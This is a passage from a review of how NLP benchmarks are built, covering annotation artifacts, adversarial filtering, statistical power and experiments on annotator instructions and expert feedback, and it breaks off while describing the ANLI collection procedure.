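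R also doesn't depend on why an example is predictable, so AFLite can delete sound, easy questions along with flawed ones. Examples with wrong labels are hard to predict, so the filter tends to keep them. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 examples (2%) have wrong labels and the filter keeps a quarter of the data. If it keeps all the mislabelled examples, they make up 8% of the filtered data. But when Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels in their artificial data, AFLite deleted most of the flipped examples, perhaps because the planted clues agreed with the new labels. Real labelling mistakes may be less regular.

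### Which patterns count as clues

Le Bras and colleagues define a spurious bias as an unintended correlation between input and label, but this definition doesn't specify how to recognise one. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language understanding task. They call a task a competency problem if each label is equally likely given any one word, so with two labels, p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

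Most film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are positive, and a company that only wants to sort reviews should use that fact. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "far from" or be sarcastic, and decides from the whole sentence. A test of understanding should therefore not be answerable from that word alone.

Gardner and colleagues model biased writing as rejection sampling. A writer draws an example from an unbiased source. If it combines a certain word with a certain label, the writer throws it away with probability r and draws again. Suppose that, of 100 draws containing "amazing", 50 are positive and 50 negative, and the writer rejects 40% of the negative ones (r = 0.4). That leaves 50 positive and 30 negative examples, so 62.5% of the remaining examples with "amazing" are positive. In general, this share is p = 1/(2 − r). Gardner and colleagues claim only that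 the model's results look much like those of real writers, not that people write this way.

The model comes with a test for clues, the z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. For NLI, with three labels, p₀ is 1/3. Suppose 45% of a word's occurrences are labeled "neutral". By the same reasoning as before, a writer would produce this rate by rejecting about 39% of the draws that pair the word with another label. If the word occurs 1,000 times, the denominator is 0.0149 and z = 0.1167/0.0149, or about 7.8. If it occurs 50 times, the denominator is 0.0667 and z is 1.75.

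A z of 1.75 would be borderline for a single word, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and many would reach that value by chance. With a correction for this, Gardner and colleagues' threshold is a z of about 5, which a word with a 45% rate reaches at around 400 occurrences. A small dataset can therefore pass the test when a larger one, written by annotators with the same habits, fails.

Gardner and colleagues summarise this by writing that realistic datasets deviate more from competency problems as they grow. That is misleading, because the rate stays at 45% however much data the same writers produce, and only the evidence for the deviation grows. But a model can use that evidence too, so a larger training set lets it pick up weaker biases in the data.

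Their experiment with single words fits this account. They gave models one word as the entire input, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For a model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. But the two models had different architectures, and one-word inputs are unusual for both.

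The test also finds clues that pointwise mutual information ranks low. When labels are balanced, that measure orders words only by p̂, so it favours rare words with extreme rates. The words with the highest z for the neutral label in SNLI are "for" and "to", very common words that are only slightly associated with that label and that a designer would be unlikely to think of banning.

In theory, writers' different habits cancel out as the number of writers grows, but habits they all share do not. Giving every writer the same written instructions and sample sentences can create shared habits. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise designers to reduce this priming, for instance by using pictures as prompts or giving writers random words to include. WinoGrande's anchor words are an example of the second approach.

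They also analyse a rule under which people make small edits to existing examples and label the results. Under strong independence assumptions, this removes word clues from biased data in practice only if the edits change the label about half the time. In edits of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the median rate of label change per word was 43%, and most word clues disappeared. In edits of IMDb film reviews, the label changed every time and the clues remained, probably because people turning bad reviews into good ones kept adding words like "amazing".

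Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that words will correlate with labels even if nobody is biased. Suppose 10% of positive reviews negate a word of criticism ("it wasn't disappointing") and 30% of negative reviews negate a word of praise ("it wasn't great"). Words of praise then occur in 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, 75% of the reviews that contain words of praise are positive. For no word to be informative, both kinds of review would have to use negation exactly half the time. Larger grammars add more such conditions, so Eisenstein concludes that texts that meet them all are vanishingly rare.

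Eisenstein's preferred test is whether changing a word would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is the dangerous one because it may vanish or reverse among other reviewers. This criterion is also incomplete. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features usually classed as spurious do affect the label. For example, removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes whether the premise entails it, but the presence of "not" alone should not determine the label.

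This objection weakens Gardner and colleagues' claim about what language is like, but test designers can still aim to meet their condition by deliberately balancing praise and negation. The objection also weakens the case for automated filters, which use only correlations and so treat "pizza" and "amazing" in the same way. A person who knows the task can tell them apart and write a rule, such as requiring that the names of actors vary independently of the verdict in film reviews. Le Bras and colleagues reasonably reply that such rules cover only the clues that designers can recognise and list.

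Before writing rules or filtering data, designers must decide what the benchmark measures, and many do not. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises the 445 language model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*. It reports that more than half used a contested definition of the skill they tested or did not define it, and slightly less than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark can be sound even if nobody has published a defence of it, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in concluding that many benchmarks are largely useless. But without a definition, nobody can tell whether a question that a filter deleted contained an unintended clue or tested part of the skill.

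### Whether designers can, or should, remove every correlation

If correlations between single words and labels are suspect, so are correlations between word pairs and labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the label of each pair without learning what "not" does. It will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

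Balancing pairs as well would remove this shortcut but can also make the task impossible to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs would mean listing each one once with the answer 0 and once with the answer 1, so the pair would no longer predict the answer. By extension, a dataset in which every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, contains no usable signal.

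The logic is valid, but no sensible procedure goes that far. Balancing whole texts would mean giving each of them every label, and most of those labels would be wrong. A filter can't do this because it only deletes, and AFLite stops well before it runs out of examples. The argument better describes a tendency, in which filtering with stronger adversary models removes subtler correlations and moves a dataset towards the point where nothing predictable remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky ask, without answering, whether there is a stage in between at which all the spurious correlations are gone and enough signal is left.

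They also doubt that designers should look for it. Ordinary texts leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions: people are happy when they receive a gift, and a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large. Each assumption has exceptions, so each is a correlation that a strict designer would balance out. A model trained on the balanced data would not learn that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

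This argument is strong for training data but weaker for tests, because a model doesn't need to learn anything from a test set. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets. But if a filter removed every question that can be answered from default assumptions, the remaining test would consist mostly of exceptions. A model that always expected the unusual reading could score well on it and still read ordinary text poorly.

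Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the history of filtered benchmarks as an arms race. Within a year or two of release, the best scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande reached 93% and 90%. They suspect that larger models found subtler clues, but the scores would also have risen if the models had become better at the task.

One proposed alternative is to stop training models on large datasets made for a single task, and to give them a handful of examples or none. A model can't learn the habits of a dataset's writers if it never trains on their work. This removes the cause of the inflated SNLI scores, but some clues aren't specific to one dataset. For example, any model that has read enough legal text can notice an answer option that reads like real law.

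### Benchmarks made from a model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for benchmarks: high scores should mean that a model is good at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test should be able to detect meaningful differences between models, and it should not reward models with harmful social biases. They argued in 2021 that no current benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four, and that filtering doesn't address the causes of these failures.

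Their main argument concerns the first criterion, that a test must cover the full range of language and skills the task involves. A filter may remove clues, but it also removes whatever the adversary already does well. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate questions depend on negation, and the adversary gets 99% of those right and 70% of the other 700. A filter that keeps only the adversary's mistakes keeps 3 negation questions and 210 others. A new model that doesn't understand negation could lose up to 30 percentage points on the original candidates as a result, but at most 1.4 on the filtered benchmark.

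Selecting examples that an adversary model gets wrong also lets another model rank higher merely by making different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could achieve this by pretraining a model only on data that the adversary had not used. They add that anyone can build a benchmark entirely from a given model's errors, provided it makes some. Its score of zero on that benchmark then doesn't show how good the model is.

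Bowman and Dahl don't think having experts write the questions would solve the problem. Researchers who write a benchmark favour the phenomena that their field studies, and they control the data used to evaluate their own systems. Expert-written questions suit a diagnostic test of a known weakness better than a broad benchmark. Bowman and Dahl prefer to start with good crowdsourced data and have experts fill gaps and correct artifacts. This limits the skew but doesn't remove it, since experts still decide what counts as a gap.

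Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, defend the opposite approach. Dynabench is a web platform for adversarial data collection in successive rounds, each against stronger models. The paper doesn't answer Bowman and Dahl directly, but it takes up similar objections:

- Adversarial examples may be unnatural. Kiela and colleagues accept the risk and recommend combining them with ordinary data, preferably data that occur naturally.
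- The data may depend too much on one model. They propose using several models with different architectures at once.
- Writers may chase each model's latest weakness while new models forget earlier lessons. Developers should therefore test on all the rounds, as well as on good fixed test sets.
- Nobody can include models that don't exist yet. Here the reply is "Obviously, we can't", followed by the hope that a group of good models is a reasonable stand-in.
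- The method is expensive. An example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI, an adversarial NLI dataset. The higher price may be worth paying if the benchmark lasts longer.

Defenders of adversarial data collection also argue that a system that deals with people in critical settings must handle the worst case, which average accuracy on ordinary data doesn't measure. But examples written against one model are bad cases for that model, and another model's worst cases may be different. Writing examples against several models reduces this problem, and writing new ones against each new model avoids it.

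Bowman and Dahl welcome periodic contests in which people try to fool each of several systems, and Kiela and colleagues want to keep fixed test sets. They still disagree about whether adversarial examples, once collected, make a fair fixed test for later models. In a keynote abstract in the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Bowman calls a fair test of this kind "essentially impossible", because adversarial collection can make the mix of phenomena unrepresentative of the task and can shift rankings arbitrarily against systems that resemble the current best. Bowman still recommends the method for collecting training data, finding weaknesses and running live comparisons.

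Much depends on a filter's rule for deletion, so "essentially impossible" is too strong a claim about filters in general. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tested seven models on 2,665 questions about Taiwan and deleted only those that all seven answered correctly, which left 1,696. This removes the same number of correct answers from each model, so it cannot change the ranking of the seven. It could change how a model outside the group ranks, but when the researchers repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh, the order again stayed the same. However, the rule removes few clues, because a question with a clue stays if even one model gets it wrong.

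*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes scoring models on items chosen with their own outputs as circular analysis, which is a good reason to test models that took no part in the selection. The paper also points out that fixed rules exclude data before anyone runs a model, and cites a benchmark on drugs and their targets where every model did worse on the cases that the eligibility rule had excluded. WinoGrande's limit of 15 to 30 words per sentence is a rule of the same kind. The advantage of a written rule is that readers can see what it excludes, whereas finding out what a filter excludes requires studying the deleted examples.

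### Harder tests or larger ones

Bowman and Dahl's third criterion gives the best practical reason to want difficult questions. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes one error in twenty, as does going from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting the first improvement takes about a hundred times as many examples. They cite *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) for this figure.

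Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. When two models answer the same questions, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If D is the share of such questions and Δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

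n ≈ 7.85 · D / Δ²

In an example from Card and colleagues, two models disagree on 10% of questions and their accuracy differs by two percentage points. The formula gives about 1,960 questions for 80% power, and their simulation finds nearly 80% power with 2,000. With 500 questions, the power is only about 25%.

The hundredfold estimate assumes that D stays the same while Δ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which divides Δ² by 100. But D has to be small when both models are very accurate. Models with accuracies of 98% and 98.1% can disagree on at most 3.9% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake. Card and colleagues fitted a formula for how often strong models agree, using ten models on a popular set of benchmarks. By this formula, strong models disagree on about 12.5% of questions at 80% accuracy and 1.6% at 98%. The numbers of questions needed are then about 9,800 and 126,000,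 a ratio of 13. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives a ratio of about 12.

The hundredfold figure is therefore too high for typical models. It applies only if the models at 80% already disagree on fewer than 4% of questions, as two versions of the same system might. The underlying point still holds, because many test sets were too small to reliably detect even the improvements that researchers were reporting in 2020. SST-2, a sentiment benchmark, has 1,821 test examples, enough to reliably detect a gain of about one point over the best model of the time, but the average gain in papers claiming a new best result was 0.57 points.

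The correction makes larger tests more affordable. Under Bowman and Dahl's cost assumptions, wages for 126,000 examples would be about $270,000, though more careful writing and checking would increase that.

Filtering adds less statistical power than it seems to. McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly, so deleting questions that both get right reduces compute and lowers scores but doesn't make the benchmark better at telling the models apart. Making questions harder increases power only if writers then produce more questions on which models disagree for the same effort. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, cut 23,250 questions to 7,262 by removing those that models could answer with little use of the image or that nearly all models got right. The gap between the five best and five worst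 models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points. But a gap one fifth larger doesn't make up for losing more than two thirds of the questions, so the smaller set is probably less sensitive to differences between models than the full one.

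## Controlled experiments on instructions, training and expert feedback

Readers can see what a written rule excludes, but writers may still find a way around it. Researchers have tested this by giving several groups the same writing task with different instructions. They judge the results by partial-input tests, how well people agree on the labels, the human-model gap and how much a model learns from the data.

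Clear rules help people who only label existing items. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) gave 307 participants full rules, incomplete rules or general standards, offered half of them a bonus, and reports that clear rules and higher pay improved performance. Writing is harder to control with rules, because an item usually has one right label, while a premise can be contradicted in countless ways. If a rule excludes some of those ways, the writer's next easiest choice may be just as predictable.

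### Rules about words

Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, tested a simple rule that required annotators to use certain words. They hired 15 Mechanical Turk workers for each of three versions of the SNLI task, and each worker wrote 45 sentences. The first group followed the original instructions. The second had to include in each sentence a word the researchers chose because the first group had seldom used it with that label. The third could pick one of five such words.

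Their artifact score is the accuracy of a model that sees only the hypotheses, minus the accuracy of random guessing.

| Instructions | Artifact score (points) | Time for 45 sentences | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required word | 18.9 | 24 minutes | $12.57 |
| One of five words | 11.1 | 39 minutes | $9.35 |
| One given word | 9.7 | 53 minutes | $6.76 |

The rule halved the artifact score but more than doubled the working time. Four of the 15 people with a single required word said a sentence sometimes seemed impossible to write. They earned little more than half as much per hour as the first group. At equal hourly pay, their sentences would have cost about 25 cents each instead of 11.

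The sample was very small, and the published significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Han and colleagues trained and tested their classifier 100 times per group and treated the runs as separate observations, although all 100 runs in a group used data from the same 15 people. A few workers with unusual habits could have shifted the scores.

*OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) made a larger comparison while building a Chinese NLI corpus of 56,000 pairs with 145 university students of Chinese or other languages. The researchers started with MNLI's instructions, then asked for three sentences per label instead of one, expecting writers to run out of easy ideas. The new pairs were harder, but negation words signalled contradiction even more strongly than before. The researchers therefore tried two stricter versions. In one, they offered a bonus for variety and for contradictions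 without negation. In the other, they allowed a negation word in only one of the three contradictions and cut the pay of writers who broke the rule.

To compare the four sets, they used a RoBERTa model trained on a machine translation of MNLI, which had not learned these writers' habits.

| Instructions | RoBERTa accuracy | Pairs on which all five labels agree | Word most tied to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
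| One sentence per label | 78.9% | 62.1% | "any" (87 of 90 uses) |
| Three per label | 77.3% | 63.5% | "any" (97 of 103) |
| Three, with a bonus for variety | 71.3% | 57.2% | "any" (198 of 212) |
| Three, with negation limited | 70.8% | 57.6% | "only" (179 of 216) |

The stricter instructions lowered the model's accuracy by about eight points. Some of this drop may reflect less certain labels, since full agreement also fell by about five points. Asking for several sentences also had some of the intended effect. In the set with limited negation, RoBERTa scored 73.5% on the first sentence a student wrote for a label and 68.7% on the third.

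The limit on negation removed negation words from the list of clues in that set, but two Chinese words for "only" took their place. A writer who may not deny a claim can still make it false by narrowing it, for instance by writing that only one country has a feature that the premise ascribes to several. When Hu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, it scored 65.0% on the test set, which came entirely from the two stricter sets, compared with a published figure of 62.0% for MNLI. The stricter rules made the corpus harder for a model trained on other data, but a model trained on the corpus could still learn its writers' habits.

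### Revising the rules as the data come in

If writers respond to one ban by forming another habit, the rules should change as new habits appear. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* with three groups of Mechanical Turk workers over five weekly rounds. They selected 121 people through a writing test and divided them into groups with similar skills. Of these, 37, 30 and 32 took part. Each group wrote about 3,500 NLI examples per round from sentences in *Slate* magazine.

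The baseline group wrote under MNLI-style instructions throughout. For the other two, five researchers with graduate training in linguistics examined the data after each round. They trained RoBERTa on everything collected so far, tested it with the hypotheses alone, measured which words went with which labels and read the sentences for repeated strategies. They then changed the task in two ways:

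- They banned words that were strongly tied to a label. By the last round, writers could not use "any", "never", "no", "nothing", "not", "only", "always" or "all" in a contradiction.
- They offered an optional challenge with each task, for a bonus of 5 to 10 cents per sentence. There were 12 challenges in all. One, as Parrish and colleagues define it, was to use none of the premise's nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Given a premise about someone who doesn't floss while driving, a worker wrote "The woman has an automated car."

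The third group also had a chatroom where workers could ask the linguists questions.

Models were about five points less accurate on the linguists' data than on the baseline data. Agreement was somewhat lower as well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.71 for the baseline, 0.66 with linguists and 0.64 with linguists and chat. A RoBERTa model trained only on MNLI shows how the difference arose. These are its accuracies on the checked examples collected up to each point:

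| Group | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84% | 87% |
| Linguists | 82% | 82% |
| Linguists and chat | 86% | 84% |

The linguists made no changes until after round 1, so two points of the five-point gap between the first two groups existed before they intervened. The other three arose because the baseline data became easier. The revised rules seem to have kept the data from getting easier, which fits the idea that writers settle into routines.

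The hypothesis-only results are consistent with this. Accuracy rose in all three groups as the data grew, but more slowly in the groups with linguists. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), and in every group a model could still do better than chance using only the hypotheses.

The rules did not make the data better for training in general. Models trained on the three datasets performed about equally on MNLI's other genres and on ANLI. The linguists' data helped on parts of HANS, which tests whether models assume that a hypothesis follows whenever its words come from the premise. That gain appeared in the fourth and fifth rounds, after the linguists had introduced challenges about shared words, and it was statistically significant only for a model that had already been trained on MNLI. Targeting a particular shortcut can therefore reduce a model's reliance on it.

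The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data. Only about half of the third group joined it, and the number of active members fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. The result is therefore better evidence about offering a chatroom to Mechanical Turk workers than about the potential of expert conversation. The optional challenges may have had more potential, since workers attempted only 29% of them without the chatroom and 21% with it. In a survey afterwards, more than half of the workers in these groups said they would have attempted more for higher pay.

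### Changing the starting point

Designers can also leave the rules alone and change what the writer starts from. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared MNLI's protocol with four altered versions, collecting 8,500 training examples for each from Wikipedia text:

- **Paragraph.** The writer reads a whole paragraph instead of one sentence.
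- **Edited premise.** The three answer boxes already contain copies of the premise, which the writer can edit or delete.
- **Edited neighbour.** The boxes contain a different sentence that resembles the premise.
- **Contrast.** The writer sees two similar premises. One new sentence must be true only of the first premise and another must be false only of the first.

The researchers hoped that longer texts would lead to more varied inferences, and that ready-made text would reduce typing and keep each writer's three sentences similar. However, the ready-made text did not make the work faster, as writers took three to four minutes per prompt under every protocol.

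Ready-made text reduced the clues. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. When writers edited the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no strong new link replaced it. The strongest remaining clue was "years", with 135 of its 239 uses in neutral sentences. In the contrast data, the top clue was again "only", with 176 of its 228 uses in contradictions.

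The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the data would make better training material. They trained RoBERTa and another language model, XLNet, on each dataset, then on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, and averaged the scores.

| Protocol | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | SuperGLUE average, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE average, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
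| Baseline | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edited premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edited neighbour | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast (two labels only) | 56.9% | 69.2 | 66.3 |

Poor labels don't explain the fall in hypothesis-only accuracy. Given both sentences, RoBERTa scored 84.8% on the baseline data and 82.9% on the edited-premise data, a drop of about two points. Given only the hypothesis, it scored more than 17 points lower on the edited-premise data than on the baseline data.

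Every altered protocol produced a lower SuperGLUE average than the baseline. Bowman and colleagues call this conclusively negative, but they overstate the gap when they describe the altered data as substantially worse. With XLNet, the altered protocols trailed by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. With RoBERTa, roughly half the baseline's lead comes from one of the eight tasks, a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge on which few of their models beat chance. The results do show that none of the changes helped. The order of work makes this more convincing, because the baseline came first and many of the 19 professional writers worked on several protocols, so they had more practice and feedback by the time they reached the altered versions.

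The researchers suggest that the open-ended baseline encourages a kind of creativity that is useful in training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Usefulness in training matters less for a test set, but the experiment can't show whether edited premises produce a better test set, because the researchers didn't collect any and did not have a second person check the labels.

### Training and selecting the writers

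The strongest evidence for expert feedback comes from *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, in which Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four protocols for writing multiple-choice questions. Everyone read a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four answer options. The baseline group did only this, while a second group also wrote a short explanation of each question, in the hope that it would make them think harder about their work.

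The expert protocol had more steps:

1. Workers took a tutorial with two quizzes. In each, they compared pairs of questions and picked the one that was less ambiguous, more difficult or more creative, or that had better wrong answers.
2. Each worker then wrote four questions, and three experts graded them on clarity, creativity, how closely someone would have to read the passage and whether the wrong answers were tempting. The best 60% of workers continued.
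3. Three small writing rounds followed. After each, three experts graded at least four questions per worker, and the best 80% of workers continued.
4. Those who continued received a bonus and a message. It compared their scores with the average and listed their best and worst questions, along with any that the graders had found ambiguous.
5. The remaining workers wrote the questions for the final dataset.

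A fifth of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the last step. In the fourth protocol, experts graded the first small round, and the best workers graded after that.

Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions. The researchers estimated human accuracy on a random sample of 500 questions per protocol, with ten labels per question. They then measured the human-model gap for RoBERTa and for UnifiedQA, a stronger model trained on 15 question-answering datasets. "Unanimous" refers to the questions in the sample whose labels all agreed.

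| Protocol | RoBERTa gap, whole sample | UnifiedQA gap, whole sample | RoBERTa gap, unanimous | UnifiedQA gap, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Explanations | 8.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | 11.3 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | 12.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

On unanimous questions, expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between human and model accuracy for both models. On the whole sample, the gap for UnifiedQA was no wider with expert feedback (3.0 points) than at baseline (3.3). Expert feedback lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by 2.7 points, but it also lowered human accuracy by 3.1. Some of the questions were evidently harder because they were less clear.

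Nangia and colleagues prefer the unanimous questions because their labels are the most certain, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But only 271 of the expert protocol's questions were unanimous, compared with 340 for the baseline, so a designer using that protocol would have to discard more questions. The samples are also small. RoBERTa's gap is 6.9 points larger with expert feedback than without it, about two and a half times the standard error. UnifiedQA's gap is 3.8 points larger, slightly less than twice the standard error, so that difference could be due to chance.

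Expert feedback also reduced the clues that let a model answer without seeing the question. Given only the passage and the answer options, RoBERTa chose correctly 69.9% of the time on the baseline data and 52.0% on the expert data. Guessing would yield 25%. The improvement may be greater than these figures suggest, because 15% of the expert questions were generic ("Which of the following is true?"), compared with 3% in the baseline, and a model hardly needs to see such a question to answer it. However, the feedback did not remove the clue in answer length, as the correct option tended to be longer than the wrong ones in all four datasets.

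Neither of the cheaper substitutes for experts worked well. About half of the explanations were copies or near copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial. Ordinary workers graded questions inconsistently, with an alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.65 for the experts. Nangia and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 90 models. In the crowd-feedback protocol, difficulty rose most between the first and second rounds, after the only round that experts graded.

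The trial does not separate the effect of teaching from the effect of selection. The protocol gave workers feedback while removing those with low grades, so the final writers may have been better from the start. The difference matters to designers because choosing good writers takes one graded test, while teaching them takes several rounds of messages. A fifth group that received feedback but had no workers removed would have helped to separate the two effects.

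Current models are also far stronger than RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, and even in 2021 the better of the two scored within about three points of people on the expert questions as a whole. The trial shows that expert feedback can make questions harder than the same workforce would otherwise write, but not that those questions would challenge a model today. Expert feedback may also not be the most effective way to make questions harder. The instructions for two older question sets, QuAIL and CosmosQA, steered writers towards specific kinds of reasoning, and those sets were harder for the same 90 models than the expert questions. Their passages came from different sources, however, so the instructions may not be the cause.

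*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving writers feedback on a more complex task. It followed two groups for about a year as they created test conversations for chatbots that look up documents before answering. The writers asked a question, checked which documents the system found, searched for better ones and corrected the system's reply. Seven in-house writers at IBM, where the researchers work, could talk to the researchers directly. Forty others worked for an outside company, whose representative relayed all instructions and feedback.

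In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy, and the researchers told both to ask more demanding questions. The later conversations differed greatly:

| Measure | Direct contact | Through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 127 | 491 |
| Question-and-answer turns per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Turns whose answer the writer had to correct | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages per conversation | 17.1 | 7.3 |

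Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer contact raises quality but reduces quantity and diversity. But much of the difference in quality comes from length. Per turn, the in-house writers corrected 92% of the answers and found 2.3 passages, compared with 71% and 1.7 for the outside writers. The outside writers had corrected about 28% in the pilot, so feedback through an intermediary may also have worked, although the researchers improved the writing software at the same time.

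Reviewers later accepted 110 of the 127 in-house conversations (87%) and 173 of the 251 outside ones (69%). But this was not a randomised trial. The in-house writers were generally more experienced and earned an hourly wage, while the outside writers earned a fee per accepted conversation. Either difference could explain why the in-house group wrote fewer but longer conversations.

### Feedback while the writer is still writing

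In most of these experiments, writers learned about their habits only after submitting their work, or not at all. The IBM study was an exception because its software showed hints during the work, for example when the writer had corrected few answers. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) presents VAIDA, a system that gives feedback on each NLI example before the writer submits it. It calculates seven measures, such as how many new words the example adds, how much the hypothesis resembles the premise and whether its phrases are typical of one label. The writer sees each measure as a red, yellow or green circle with an explanation, and also sees an estimate of how likely a reviewer is to accept the example. The writer can then revise the example or ask the software to replace the most telling words. Reviewers can also use a program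 called TextFooler to alter a weak example.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested parts of the system with 23 people who wrote examples and eight who reviewed them, mostly software professionals and students. Each person used several versions in random order. With the full system, writers reported less effort and frustration, and the level of artifacts fell by 45.8%. Models also did worse on the new examples. On examples written with the version that included TextFooler, performance was 31.3% lower for BERT, 22.5% lower for RoBERTa and 15.0% lower for GPT-3 than on examples written without any help.

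The software measured artifacts with the same index that it showed to the writers, so the fall in artifacts shows only that writers can improve a score they are shown. The loss of accuracy in the last version is partly due to TextFooler, which changes words to mislead models. The main results don't include human accuracy on the altered examples, some of which may have become unclear. Each version had only 69 examples, three per writer. The researchers present the system as a prototype and did not test it in a full-scale collection.

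Live feedback is promising mainly because it makes the work easier. Han and colleagues' required words also reduced artifacts, but they made the task much more tiring. If VAIDA's gains held up under independent measures, with paid crowdworkers and thousands of examples, designers could reduce artifacts without making the work harder.

### What expert supervision costs

Two of the trials recorded supervision costs in enough detail to compare. The figures below include the experts' time but not the platform's fees.

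| Task and protocol | Cost per example | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question, baseline | $1.75 | – |
| Multiple-choice question, expert feedback | $4.23 | 142% |
| NLI pair, baseline | $0.38 | – |
| NLI pair, linguists revise the rules | $0.50 | 31% |
| NLI pair, linguists and chatroom | $0.60 | 58% |

The expert protocol cost $3.76 per question, excluding the experts' time. The crowd-feedback protocol cost more, at $5, because it paid workers about $85 to grade work for each writer who qualified. Replacing the experts with other workers also lowered the quality.

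Most of the extra money went to the workers. Each person who reached the final round had earned about $120 over six or seven hours of training, and the researchers excluded the questions written during training from the dataset. The experts spent about 30 minutes grading each worker per round, which Nangia and colleagues describe as hard to scale. At that rate, 100 writers need 50 hours of grading per round. Linguists who revise shared rules have less of this problem because they study the data as a whole. Parrish and colleagues' linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week, compared with one hour for the baseline, and the chatroom took another eight to ten.

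Training is a fixed cost, so it adds less per question in a larger dataset. It added about $3,900 to the cost of the 1,580 expert questions, including the experts' time. If the same writers had produced 10,000 questions at the usual $1.75 each, the average cost, including training, would have been about $2.14. But if 30 people wrote all 10,000, each would contribute more than 300 on average, and the dataset would depend heavily on their individual habits.

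Keeping only unanimous questions raises the cost per question. About 58% of the expert questions and 71% of the baseline ones qualified, so each usable question costs roughly $7.20 and $2.50 respectively, not counting the labels needed to identify them. In return, the designer gets a gap with RoBERTa twice as large.

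## Controlled experiments with models as opponents or as writers

Expert feedback is slow and expensive, but a language model can answer a question in seconds at almost no cost, so a writer can find out immediately whether the question is too easy. Some researchers have used models as the writer's opponent in this way. Others have had models write the questions and people check them.

### Adversarial NLI, round by round

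Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had Mechanical Turk workers write hypotheses against a live model. Their dataset, ANLI, grew over three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A worker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model labelled the pair at once, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label.
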